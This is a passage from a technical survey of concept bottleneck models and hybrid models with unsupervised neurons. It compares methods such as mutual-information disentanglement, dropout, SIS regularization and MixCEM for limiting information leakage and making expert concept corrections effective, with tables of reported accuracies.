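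### How the three methods compared in 2023

Zabounidis and colleagues trained hybrids with each method and ran their three intervention tests. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Data | Method | Unedited | True concepts | Swapped concepts | Swapped unsupervised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| | Covariance penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
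| | Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| | Mutual information | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| CUB, species labels | None | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| | Covariance penalty | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| | Whitening | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| | Mutual information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| OAI | None | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| | Covariance penalty | 72 | 82 | 56 | 57 |
| | Whitening | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
| | Mutual information | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |
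| CUB, photograph labels | None | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
| | Covariance penalty | 76 | 77 | 72 | 2 |
| | Whitening | 77 | 79 | 74 | 2 |
| | Mutual information | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |

On CIFAR-100, only the mutual-information method made the model depend on its concepts. Given the true superclass, that model picked the right class 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the ordinary hybrid. Given another image's superclass, its accuracy fell to 8%. This is still above the 5% limit for independent neurons, so $u$ must have contained some information about the superclass. Whitening and the covariance penalty changed almost nothing. A code like the one with beavers and chairs would produce this pattern, although we can't tell from the experiments what the neurons encoded.

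The linear methods did better on the birds with species-level labels and on the knees. Whitening raised the knee model's accuracy with true concepts from 78% to 90%. With swapped concepts, its accuracy fell to 38%, about the same as an ordinary bottleneck's. But swapping its unsupervised values also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 56%, so the model relied on both sets of neurons. The mutual-information model's accuracy fell only from 67% to 66% in that test, and the model was practically independent of $u$.

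None of the methods removed all the concept information on the bird data. The species-level concepts determine the species, so unsupervised neurons that are independent of those concepts contain no information about the species. Accuracy with swapped concepts should then fall to about 0.5%, but the lowest was 19%.

The number of unsupervised neurons mattered less with the stronger methods. On the species-labeled birds and the knees, accuracy with true concepts held up under whitening and the mutual-information method as the number of neurons rose to 64, but declined under the covariance penalty, as in ordinary hybrids. On CIFAR-100, this accuracy kept rising under the mutual-information method.

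The swap tests matter because they do not depend on CLUB, which Zabounidis and colleagues used both to train these models and to estimate overlap afterward. A hybrid trained to lower the CLUB estimate could still encode overlapping information in a way that CLUB does not detect, so a low estimate by itself is weak evidence of low overlap.

### Whether accuracy suffers

In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues defined a class of hybrids, called disentangled concept-residual models, that are designed to reduce overlap between the concepts and the unsupervised neurons. They also proposed a new method within this class that, like some earlier ones, minimizes mutual information. They report stronger reliance on the concepts and better response to interventions "without sacrificing predictive performance".

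The 2023 results are less favorable. Compared with an ordinary hybrid, the earlier mutual-information method did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it reduced accuracy by three points on each version of the bird data and by five on the knee data. Its 67% accuracy on the knee data was even below the 69% of an ordinary bottleneck. The new method may have eliminated these losses, but there is reason to expect some loss of accuracy whenever the concepts are complete.

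In that case, an ordinary hybrid's advantage over a bottleneck must come from the duplicate concept information in $u$, not from missing concepts. The duplicate gives the final layer a second estimate of each concept when the first is wrong. The knee bottleneck reaches 96% with true concepts, so most of its mistakes come from misread findings. The ordinary hybrid avoids some of these mistakes by using $u$, but loses this backup when the overlap is removed. The final layer could still learn to use $u$ as a signal that a concept estimate is wrong, but semi-independent training prevents this by giving the layer true concepts instead of estimates during training.

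CIFAR-100 is different because the unsupervised neurons mainly need to supply the position within a superclass, and they can still do this when they are independent of the concepts. For the noisy bird labels, Zabounidis and colleagues concluded in 2023 that disentanglement only hurt, because it forced the final layer to use incorrect concepts.

Whether the 2023 method sacrifices accuracy also depends on whether it is compared with an ordinary hybrid or an ordinary bottleneck. It outperformed the ordinary bottleneck by 49 points on CIFAR-100, 26 on the photograph-labeled birds and one on the species-labeled birds.

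Some datasets are also too easy to test whether a method destroys useful information. On Animals with Attributes 2, with all 85 attributes as concepts, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 92.3% accuracy for a bottleneck with rounded concepts and 92.9% for a black-box network. A hybrid could therefore lose everything in $u$ and still come close to the black box. With only nine attributes, the same kind of bottleneck reaches 68.2% while the black box stays at 92.5%, so a method that destroyed useful information would clearly lose accuracy.

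### Why removing overlap may not be sufficient

Debot and Marra argue that removing overlap is neither sufficient nor necessary for predictions to depend only on the concepts. It is not sufficient because $u$ can still contain task-relevant information unrelated to the concepts. For example, the ideal CIFAR-100 hybrid has no overlap, but its two modes would agree on only about 20% of images because in bottleneck mode it has to guess among the five classes of a superclass.

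In the 2023 results, swapping the unsupervised values of the mutual-information model on CIFAR-100 lowered its accuracy from 60% to 11%, so at least 49% of its predictions changed. This model showed by far the least sign of overlap of the four, but it relied heavily on $u$.

If the concepts are complete, neurons that are independent of the concepts are also independent of the label, so the final layer gains nothing from using them. The knee model comes close to this case. If the concepts are incomplete, the unsupervised neurons can improve accuracy, but only if the final layer relies on them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing.

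### Why it may not be necessary

The simplest argument against necessity is that a final layer can ignore whatever $u$ duplicates.

Debot and Marra also describe a case in which removing the duplicate does harm. It involves their rule-selecting model, where $u$ is the choice of one logic rule for each input. Suppose the concepts are complete and the task is exclusive or. The model has learned two rules, "yes if $c_1$ and not $c_2$" and "yes if $c_2$ and not $c_1$". In normal mode the selector picks one, and in bottleneck mode the model applies both and answers yes if either does:

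| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Rule the selector should pick | Normal mode | Bottleneck mode | Accuracy with a random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Either | no | no | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | First | yes | yes | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | Second | yes | yes | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | Either | no | no | 100% |

The two modes always agree, so the Sidechannel Independence Score is 100%. But the selector can only pick the right rule if $u$ contains information about the concepts. If training made $u$ independent of the concepts, the selector would have no basis for choosing a rule, because everything relevant to the task is in the concepts. Accuracy would fall to 75% if the four cases were equally common. The problem gets worse with more rules. For "the sum is 9" in the digit task, a model with one rule for each of the ten possible digit pairs would pick the right one only a tenth of the time.

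The same problem affects other readable models that use $u$ to make up for a weak final layer, such as the linear hybrid that solves XOR.

However, the example also supports the case for removing overlap, which is harmless for the original prediction but can block a correction in normal mode. Suppose the model detects both concepts, the selector picks the first rule, and the model answers no. A user then corrects $c_1$ to 0. The right answer is now yes, but the selector's choice stays the same and the first rule still gives no. The correction fails even though the score is 100%. It would work in bottleneck mode, where the second rule also applies.

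Zabounidis and colleagues want the final layer to use the concepts and respond to corrections while $u$ supplies information the concepts lack. Their 2026 finding that reducing overlap increased reliance on the concepts supports that aim. Debot and Marra instead want predictions that would stay the same without $u$. They accept that removing overlap helps somewhat, so the 2026 finding does not contradict them.

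Neither group's experiments settle the disagreement. Debot and Marra compared their penalty with methods that encourage concept use, but not with whitening or a mutual-information penalty, so their claim that independence would ruin rule selection is theoretical. The 2023 experiments of Zabounidis and colleagues used ordinary neural final layers, to which the argument about rules does not apply.

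### Keeping some dependence on purpose

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* takes a third position, that unsupervised neurons should be neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them. Its models treat the values of $c$ and $u$, before conversion to probabilities, as jointly normal, with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ that the network computes for each input. When a user sets all the concepts to new values $c^{\text{new}}$, the average of $u$ changes to

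$$\mu_u + \Sigma_{uc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(c^{\text{new}} - \mu_c)$$

If a single concept has variance 1 and covariance 0.6 with $u$, lowering the concept from 1.5 to −2 lowers the average of $u$ by 2.1. If the covariance were zero, the average would not change.

This approach addresses the failed correction by updating the concept information in $u$ when a user corrects the concept, rather than by preventing $u$ from storing it. A neuron that encodes "$c_1$ and $c_2$" needs this update, but one that gives only the position within a superclass does not.

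On the version of the bird data with 22 concepts, the model reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without unsupervised neurons. Its accuracy rose above 90% once all 22 concepts were correct. Its training also included a loss for wrong answers after corrections, so these figures don't show how much the updates contributed. As a limitation, the paper notes that the averages of $c$ and $u$ can rise and fall together across photographs while their covariance for any single photograph stays close to zero. In that case, $u$ can duplicate a concept and still hardly change when someone corrects it.

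## Limiting how much the final layer uses the unsupervised neurons

Even after training removes every duplicate from the unsupervised neurons, the final layer can still depend on them heavily. Other methods limit these neurons' influence on the output without changing what they contain. They fit the concepts first, switch the neurons off at random during training, penalize predictions that change without them, or reduce their effect on unfamiliar inputs.

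### Fitting the concepts before the extra term

Yuksekgonul and colleagues limited the correction term in their 2022 models through the order of training. Their hybrid post-hoc models start from a network that has already learned the task, and building one takes three steps:

1. For each concept, find the direction in the network's features that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. An input's position along that direction is its concept score.
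2. Fit a sparse linear layer $g$ that predicts the label from the concept scores, then freeze it.
3. Fit an extra term $r$, computed directly from the network's features, to the error that remains.

The third step solves

$$\min_r\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(g(c) + r(x),\; y\big)\big]$$

The procedure takes little compute because the original network needs no retraining. The concept weights also cannot shrink, because they are frozen before $r$ begins to learn. Examples that the concepts already classify confidently give $r$ only a weak gradient, so gradient starvation now favors the concepts.

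But nothing limits the size of $r$. On a yes-or-no task, an extra term flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss would be

$$r^*(x) = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x)}{P(\text{no} \mid x)} - g(c)$$

Adding $g(c)$ cancels the last part, so the sum is the same whatever the concept layer computes, even if its weights are random. A simpler $r$, such as a linear layer, cannot cancel $g$ as completely, but it can still outweigh it. Suppose the concept part of an arthritis model is $3c - 1.5$ and the extra term for one x-ray is 2. If the model wrongly detects bone spurs ($c = 1$), the total is 3.5. A doctor who corrects the concept to $c = 0$ lowers the total to 0.5, which is still positive, so the model still predicts arthritis.

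Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, trained post-hoc models with and without the extra term. These are their accuracies in percent on the bird photographs and on Animals with Attributes 2:

| Task | Concepts only | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 90.3 | 90.6 |
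| Animals, 9 concepts | 75.8 | 89.6 |

The extra term raises accuracy much more when concepts are missing, as intended, but these accuracies do not show how many predictions it changes. The concept scores were also poor on the birds, with an average area under the ROC curve of about 0.63 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.90 for an ordinary bottleneck with all 112 concepts. Fitting these scores first gives them priority but does not make them accurate.

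### Switching the neurons off at random

Dropout sets some of a network's values to zero at random during training. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply it to all the unsupervised neurons at once. With probability $p$, the final layer has to predict the label from the concepts alone. The average training loss is then

$$p\,L(c, 0) + (1 - p)\,L(c, u)$$

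This determines how the final layer splits weight between duplicate signals, which ordinary training does not. Suppose again that $u = c$ and that the best total weight is 4. Any split of the 4 works equally well when the neuron is on, but only $w_c = 4$ works when it is off. Only $w_c = 4$ and $w_u = 0$ together minimize both losses, so they are the best weights for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

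Dropout does not have this effect when $u$ adds information of its own. In the earlier example, a concept agrees with the answer on 80% of inputs, $u$ agrees on 90%, and their errors are independent. The best weights were 1.39 for the concept and 2.20 for $u$. With $u$ off, the best weight for the concept is still 1.39, so the same pair minimizes the loss with and without $u$. Dropout therefore leaves the weights unchanged, and the prediction still follows $u$ on every input.

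Kalampalikis and colleagues call the model they trained this way CREAM. An expert draws a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class, and the network has no connections outside this graph. The unsupervised part outputs one value per class, and each value affects only its own class. They tested CREAM on three image collections, including Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their incomplete version has eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts identify four classes but cannot separate T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, or sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. A model that uses only these concepts can therefore reach at most (4 + 2)/10 = 60% accuracy, even if it predicts them all correctly, because it can do no better than guess one class in each group of three. A second version adds three concepts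 for the season, which make it possible to separate all ten classes.

### Measuring the importance of the concepts

To measure reliance, Kalampalikis and colleagues treat the concepts and the unsupervised neurons as two players who share the credit for a prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in average loss when the final layer receives the real values of the group $S$, compared with receiving no real values. They fill in missing values with values recorded from other inputs. The credit for the concepts averages their contribution when they come first and when they come second:

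$$\phi_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(c,u) - v(u)\big]$$

The credit for the unsupervised neurons, $\phi_u$, uses the same formula with $c$ and $u$ swapped. Concept Channel Importance (CCI) is the concepts' share of the total credit, $\phi_c/(\phi_c + \phi_u)$.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 with no real values, 1.2 with the concepts alone, 0.8 with the unsupervised neurons alone and 0.4 with both. Adding the concepts reduces the loss by 0.8 without the unsupervised neurons and by 0.4 with them, so the concepts' credit is the average, 0.6. Both groups together reduce the loss by 1.6, so CCI is 0.6 / 1.6, or 0.375. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5, where both groups contribute equally.

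They also shuffled each group's values among inputs and recorded how far accuracy fell:

| Data | Accuracy (%) | Drop after shuffling concepts | Drop after shuffling unsupervised values | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 92.4 | 59 points | 35 points | 0.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 92.4 | 72 points | 3 points | 0.94 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 72.9 | 72 points | 1 point | 0.96 |
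| CelebA (smiling or not), 7 concepts | 80.0 | 30 points | 1 point | 0.92 |

The bird results are the opposite of those for the ordinary hybrid of Zabounidis and colleagues, which depended mostly on its unsupervised values. Dropout is probably not the only reason for the difference, because CREAM's unsupervised part is also unusually constrained.

On Fashion-MNIST with eight concepts, shuffling the unsupervised values lowers accuracy by 35 points, to about 57%. CREAM trained without unsupervised neurons also reached 57%, close to the 60% limit, so a user who switched these neurons off after training would probably lose little accuracy compared with a separately trained bottleneck. But the 35-point drop means that at least 35% of the predictions changed even though CCI was 0.80, so many predictions can depend on unnamed information even when CCI is high.

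In this case the dependence is mostly justified. The unsupervised values varied strongly for classes that the concepts cannot identify, such as T-shirt, shirt and ankle boot, and hardly at all for trousers. This is close to the ideal, in which the unsupervised neurons supply only the information that the concepts lack. Ordinary training did not achieve this on CIFAR-100.

### How much dropout a model needs

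Kalampalikis and colleagues trained models with dropout rates from nearly 0 to 0.99. Higher rates made the concepts more important. By the shuffle test, the concepts became more important than the unsupervised neurons at a rate of about 0.75 on the incomplete version of Fashion-MNIST and about 0.3 on the complete one. CCI crossed its threshold at lower rates, so the choice of measure affects how much dropout seems sufficient. The researchers suggest a default rate of 0.8.

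The dropout rate matters more as the number of concepts falls. On the bird dataset, removing whole groups of related concepts and retraining left accuracy nearly the same with up to 55% of the concepts gone. At a dropout rate of 0.1, CCI fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were missing, while at 0.8 it stayed above 0.5 with only about a tenth of them left.

When the concepts were complete, accuracy fell only slightly at high dropout rates. When they were incomplete, accuracy stayed level with that of a black-box network even at rates close to 1, which surprised Kalampalikis and colleagues. This may be because, as in the two-signal example, dropout does not penalize information that only $u$ provides, and even rare batches with $u$ switched on can train it if training lasts long enough.

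They also expect that widening the unsupervised part's output would increase accuracy but reduce concept importance. Their ablation experiments vary the size of the concept representations and the depth of the concept block, but not this width, so its effect in CREAM remains a conjecture. The failed corrections in hybrids with 500 unsupervised neurons make the conjecture plausible.

Dropout adds almost no computation, but it may push unnamed information into the concept activations. CREAM allows such leakage because it uses joint training and passes probabilities to its final layer. On incomplete Fashion-MNIST, the expert's graph prevented this leakage. Without the unsupervised neurons, accuracy was 57% when the restrictions between concepts and classes were in place. It rose to 68%, above the 60% limit, when those restrictions were removed, and to 90% when the concepts were also no longer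 mutually exclusive.

The graph for the birds connects every concept to every species, so it offers no such protection. The bird model predicted only 86.9% of concepts correctly, while the best comparison model reached 95.2%. Even with every concept corrected, it remained less accurate than a classifier trained on the true concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues attribute this gap to the unsupervised neurons. But shuffling those neurons lowered accuracy by only one point, so leakage into the concept activations is at least as likely an explanation.

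### Penalizing the difference between the two modes

Debot and Marra train directly against reliance. Their method, SIS regularization, adds a penalty for any difference between normal mode and bottleneck mode:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{concept}} + \beta\,D\big(p(y \mid x),\; p_B(y \mid x)\big)$$

$D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how much accuracy to give up to make the model less dependent on its unsupervised neurons.

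The Sidechannel Independence Score counts matching predictions, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, and it provides no useful gradient for training. Comparing the two modes' probabilities avoids this problem and also detects some reliance on the unsupervised neurons that the score misses. In the earlier arthritis example, the two modes agreed on every prediction, but the total variation distance between them, one possible choice for $D$, is 0.28 for a knee with spurs.

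A training step now runs the final layer twice, once with the real unsupervised values and once with a learned stand-in vector. The extra computation is small when the final layer is small. Finding a suitable $\beta$ takes more computation, because each value needs its own training run. Debot and Marra tried zero and twelve values from 0.0001 to 5.

The two-signal example shows how the penalty differs from dropout. The stand-in for $u$ is 0, its average, so bottleneck mode always follows the concept:

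| Training | Weight of concept | Weight of $u$ | Accuracy | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.39 | 2.20 | 90% | 74% |
| Dropout, any $p$ between 0 and 1 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 90% | 74% |
| Very strong penalty | 1.39 | near 0 | 80% | 100% |

The penalty can remove useful information as well as duplicate information. If $u$ only repeated the concept, the penalty would move the weight from $u$ to the concept without reducing accuracy.

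### Results with the penalty

On CelebA, SIS regularization greatly raised the SIS scores of the designs that Debot and Marra tested, and varying its strength gave different trade-offs between SIS and accuracy. On MNIST-Addition, the penalty stopped hybrids whose final layer was a small network from relying unnecessarily on the unsupervised neurons, and these hybrids could still reach high accuracy.

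Debot and Marra also compared the penalty with two alternatives on CelebA, using hybrids with a small network as the final layer. The first applies dropout to all the unsupervised neurons. It raised SIS only as far as was possible without lowering accuracy, much as the two-signal example predicts. The second, adapted from a 2024 model by Shang and colleagues, adds a separate extra term to a concept score that has its own loss for predicting the label. This method resembles post-hoc fitting. It raised SIS only slightly, so training the concepts to predict well by themselves evidently does not stop the extra term from changing the answer.

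The comparison somewhat favors the penalty, because SIS measures almost exactly what the penalty trains for. Debot and Marra describe using the average vector for unpenalized models, which may add to this advantage. The dropout models had trained with zeros, so testing them with zeros might have given higher scores.

The penalty also made corrections more effective. Debot and Marra took the most accurate unpenalized version of each design and retrained it with different penalty strengths. They then replaced predicted concepts with true ones in a random order and measured accuracy after each step.

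For the CelebA label "young", Debot and Marra used validation data to choose the most accurate linear hybrid trained with the penalty and the most accurate one trained without it. The two models' largest weights differed clearly. The concepts' share of the total absolute weight was much larger in the penalized model, which was only 0.19 points less accurate.

This small difference probably understates how much the penalty usually lowers accuracy. The penalized model was the best of 36 candidates (three layer sizes times twelve penalty strengths), while the unpenalized model was the best of three. Selecting for accuracy also favors weak penalties. The shift in weights suggests that the final layer relies less on the unsupervised neurons, but weights also depend on the scale of their inputs, so the SIS results are more direct evidence.

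### Why linear models fail at digit addition

No penalty strength made the linear hybrids both accurate and independent of their unsupervised neurons on MNIST-Addition, because of the exclusive-or pattern described earlier.

In bottleneck mode, the score for "the sum is 9" is $a_i + b_j$ plus a constant, where $a_i$ is the weight for digit $i$ in the first image and $b_j$ the weight for digit $j$ in the second. Suppose this output correctly gives yes for both (0, 9) and (1, 8). Then $a_0 + b_9$ and $a_1 + b_8$ both exceed the threshold. But

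$$(a_0 + b_8) + (a_1 + b_9) = (a_0 + b_9) + (a_1 + b_8)$$

so at least one of the pairs (0, 8) and (1, 9) also exceeds it. These add up to 8 and 10, so the output gives a false yes.

An output that never gives a false yes can thus recognize only one pair of digits, so a model with 19 such outputs handles at most 19 of the 100 possible pairs. Allowing some false answers can let the model get other pairs right, but it then gets the pairs that receive those false answers wrong. If bottleneck mode got 20% of sums right and normal mode 98%, SIS could not exceed 22%. A weak penalty leaves the model accurate but dependent on $u$, while a strong one lowers its accuracy toward the poor level of bottleneck mode.

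Logic rules can express addition, since each sum needs at most ten rules of the form "the first digit is 0 and the second is 9". Debot and Marra obtained the rules that rescued the rule-selecting model by training decision trees on the true concepts and labels. They started with a depth of one and made the trees deeper until one had more than 17 rules for "yes" or its depth exceeded 40. They then gave the model the rules from the tree with the best validation accuracy and let it learn three more. This remedy works only if a manageable number of rules can describe the task.

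### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

The methods so far use the unsupervised neurons in the same way for every input. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied what happens when an input differs from the training data, such as a noisy x-ray that a doctor can still read. If an expert corrects every concept, a linear hybrid computes

$$W_c\,c^{\text{true}} + W_u\,u(x) + b$$

The corrections repair the first term, but $u(x)$ still comes from the noisy image. It may take values that the final layer never received in training, and those values can outweigh the correct concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, using "leakage" broadly for task information that bypasses the named concepts. An ordinary bottleneck does not have this problem, because once every concept is corrected, its final layer receives the same values for a noisy image as for a clean one.

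They tested this by adding random black and white specks to test images and correcting concepts in a random order. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with vectors computed from the input, were much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even after all the concepts were corrected. The ordinary bottleneck model ended with the same accuracy on both. They propose a minimum standard that a corrected model should do at least as well as the best classifier that receives only the corrected concepts.

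Their alternative, MixCEM, gives each concept two constant vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". It adds information from the input to these vectors, but less of it when the model is unsure about the concept:

$$\text{vector}_i = \bar c_i + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i(x)$$

Here $\bar c_i$ is the constant vector, $r_i(x)$ is the extra information, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the uncertainty of the predicted concept probability in bits. At a probability of 0.99, 92% of the extra information gets through, compared with 53% at 0.9 and only 3% at 0.6. The formula therefore lets less extra information through on noisy images, where concept predictions were less certain. After a correction, the formula should keep using the uncertainty of the original prediction, because a corrected probability of 0 or 1 has zero uncertainty and would let all the extra information through.

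Training adds a loss that penalizes wrong predictions made using only the constant vectors and true concepts, so that the model can still work without the extra information. It also drops the extra vectors at random. At test time, the model averages its predictions over 50 such random versions, which increases the computation needed for each prediction. A final calibration step adjusts the concept probabilities to match their observed reliability.

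On the birds with 22 concepts, MixCEM reached 74.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 74.4% for a concept embedding model and 56.5% for an ordinary bottleneck. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM fell to 29.7% and the concept embedding model to 24.1%, so the filter did not prevent most of the loss in accuracy. Its main benefit appeared after corrections. On noisy animal photographs with nine concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to about 48% over concept embedding models.

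MixCEM also did better when a shortcut stopped working. In a version of the bird data called TravelingBirds, each species appears against one type of background during training and a different type during testing. When the models had 22 concepts and all of them were corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained to respond to interventions.

The filter depends on the model being unsure about unfamiliar inputs. If the model were confidently wrong, the filter would let the harmful information through. An expert also cannot correct a concept that noise has made unrecognizable. MixCEM fell below the minimum standard on noisy CIFAR-10 images and in part of the CelebA test, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the result to unreliable concept labels. When inputs are familiar and concept predictions are confident, the filter is almost fully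 open, so the method does little to limit how much the final layer relies on the unsupervised neurons.

### Gaps in the experiments

No experiment compares all four methods on the same task. Three of the studies use CelebA but predict different things from it. Debot and Marra predict whether a person is male, young or attractive, Kalampalikis and colleagues predict smiling, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues predict one of up to 256 combinations of attributes. The accuracies of about 85%, 80% and 36% on these tasks therefore don't show which method is best. The three studies also use different measures, with SIS in one, CCI in another and accuracy after corrections in the third.

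A strong penalty should protect a model from leakage poisoning, because the changes that noise causes in $u$ cannot affect a final layer that does not use $u$. It would be useful to test this, since Debot and Marra did not test their penalized models on altered images, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not include such models in their comparison.

All the experiments classify images, mostly with small standard networks. Debot and Marra used features from an 18-layer network for CelebA, and the largest network in the other two studies had 34 layers. Fashion-MNIST and MNIST-Addition use small grayscale images. It is unknown whether the same penalty strengths or dropout rates would suit a much larger model.

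The correction tests also used a program instead of people. It inserted the recorded concept labels, usually in a random order. A doctor would choose which concepts to check, make some mistakes and stop when the answer looked right. Higher SIS or CCI may help her notice a wrong diagnosis, but these studies do not measure whether it does.

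## Replacing the unsupervised neurons with named concepts

When the concept set is incomplete, limiting the unsupervised neurons lowers accuracy. Another approach is to add named concepts that supply the missing information. If a few more concepts could do this, the model would not need unsupervised neurons. Some models built this way are nearly as accurate as opaque networks, but this does not prove that the named concepts are responsible, because concept neurons can also carry hidden information.

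### Exchanging unnamed vectors for concepts

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP, a pretrained network that gives an image and a matching piece of text similar vectors. Concept neurons therefore need no labels. To compute the activation for "nectar", the model multiplies the image's vector by the vector for the word "nectar". An unsupervised neuron works the same way, except that the model learns its vector during training. Because only the source of the vector differs, training can gradually replace an unsupervised neuron with a named one.

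Two lists of words are needed. The base list contains general visual concepts and words that ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, connects with the classes. The longer candidate list contains nouns and adjectives from descriptions of photographs. The method then runs in a loop:

1. Add a few random unnamed vectors to the base concepts. For each batch of images, first train the concept weights using the concepts alone. Then freeze those weights and train the unnamed vectors and their weights to improve the prediction.
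2. Remove one unnamed vector and add a new vector that starts near the average of the base concepts.
3. Train the new vector to help the named concepts predict the class, while an extra loss pulls it toward words on the candidate list. Then retrain the remaining unnamed vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unnamed vectors remain.

The extra loss for a new vector $v$ is

$$L_{\text{sim}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(v, w_i)$$

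where $w_1, \dots, w_M$ are the $M$ candidate words closest to $v$. In one example, the base concepts could not separate honeybees from dragonflies, and the loop found "nectar". In another, it found "rough", which separates hawthorns from peaches.

These names are only approximate. Shang and colleagues recommend $M = 5$, and for any five nearby words, the loss is lowest when $v$ points in their average direction, which usually matches none of them exactly. The task loss can pull $v$ further from them. A neuron named "rough" may therefore respond to more than roughness.

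### Adding concepts until the extra connection matters little

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, a related method that converts a trained text classifier into a concept bottleneck model. A small language model lists the topics of every training text, and a clustering step merges similar ones. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities". CT-CBM ranks the concepts by their influence on the original classifier or by how often they occur, and adds them in that order.

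In each round, CT-CBM trains one model with only the concepts and another with a parallel connection that runs directly from the text's representation to the classes. The connection supplies whatever the concepts lack, so its importance indicates how incomplete they are. If it contributes $r$ to a class score and concept $i$ contributes $a_i c_i$, its importance is

$$\frac{|r|}{|r| + \sum_i |a_i c_i|}$$

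averaged over texts and classes. CT-CBM stops when the moving average of this value over four rounds no longer falls. It selects the round with the lowest importance and removes the connection, so the finished model has no unnamed path.

This stopping rule counts the size of each concept's contribution separately, even when the contributions cancel, so adding concepts can lower the connection's measured importance without making the concept set more complete. For example, if the connection adds 1 to a score and two concepts add 3 and −3, the connection accounts for the whole final score, but its measured importance is only 1/7, or 14%.

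### Learning from an opaque teacher

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to extra neurons because part of the prediction then no longer depends on the concepts. Their framework, CBM-Suite, uses knowledge distillation instead. The teacher, needed only during training, is an ordinary linear classifier applied directly to the image features. The concept model's final layer learns to match the teacher's scores as well as the correct labels. For a photograph of a wolf, these scores might show that "husky" is a close alternative and "teapot" is not, which the label alone doesn't show.

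Distillation trains only the final layer, after the concept neurons have finished learning, so it cannot add information to the concept activations. It helps the final layer use the information already in them, whether or not that information belongs to the named concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to examine distilled models for leakage.

CBM-Suite also adds a non-linear step. The abstract places it between the concepts and the classifier, but the method section places it inside the network that computes the concepts. Many recent models compute their concept activations with one linear layer, $W_c$, and their output with another, $W_F$. For image features $z$, this gives

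$$W_F(W_c z) = (W_F W_c)\,z$$

which is just a linear classifier on the image features. The non-linear step prevents the two layers from merging in this way.

### Combining labeled concepts with discovered features

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns these features without labels by reconstructing the original activity. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues trained one with 65,536 neurons on CLIP's image encoder and used an automatic tool to match the neurons to words. They measured interpretability by how well a neuron's activity fit its assigned word. To measure steerability, they increased a neuron's activity and compared its word with the output of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Only 19% of the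 neurons were above average on both measures.

The autoencoder also lacked neurons for 27–45% of the concepts in two lists related to its training images. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore kept the best 30,000 neurons and added supervised neurons for the missing concepts. These are the average scores for one version of LLaVA, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Neurons | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
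| Original autoencoder | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| The 30,000 retained neurons | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept neurons | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Combined model | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Most of the improvement came from removing weak neurons. The added concept neurons fit their words better than the retained ones but had less control over the output. The combined model still depends on tens of thousands of features learned without labels, so most of its unsupervised neurons are named after training rather than replaced.

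### How much accuracy the concepts recover

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the finished models with that of opaque classifiers and, where possible, a hybrid. The hybrid is the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues with its separately trained extra term. The CT-CBM figures come from the more accurate of two versions built on BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Method | Task | Named concepts | Hybrid | Opaque model |
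|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 70.0 |
| | Bird species | 62.4 | n/a | 72.1 |
| Bhan and colleagues | AG News | 91.1 | n/a | 91.0 |
| | DBpedia | 99.4 | n/a | 99.4 |
| | Medical Abstracts | 59.2 | n/a | 62.7 |
| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet100 | 85.5 | n/a | 91.3 |
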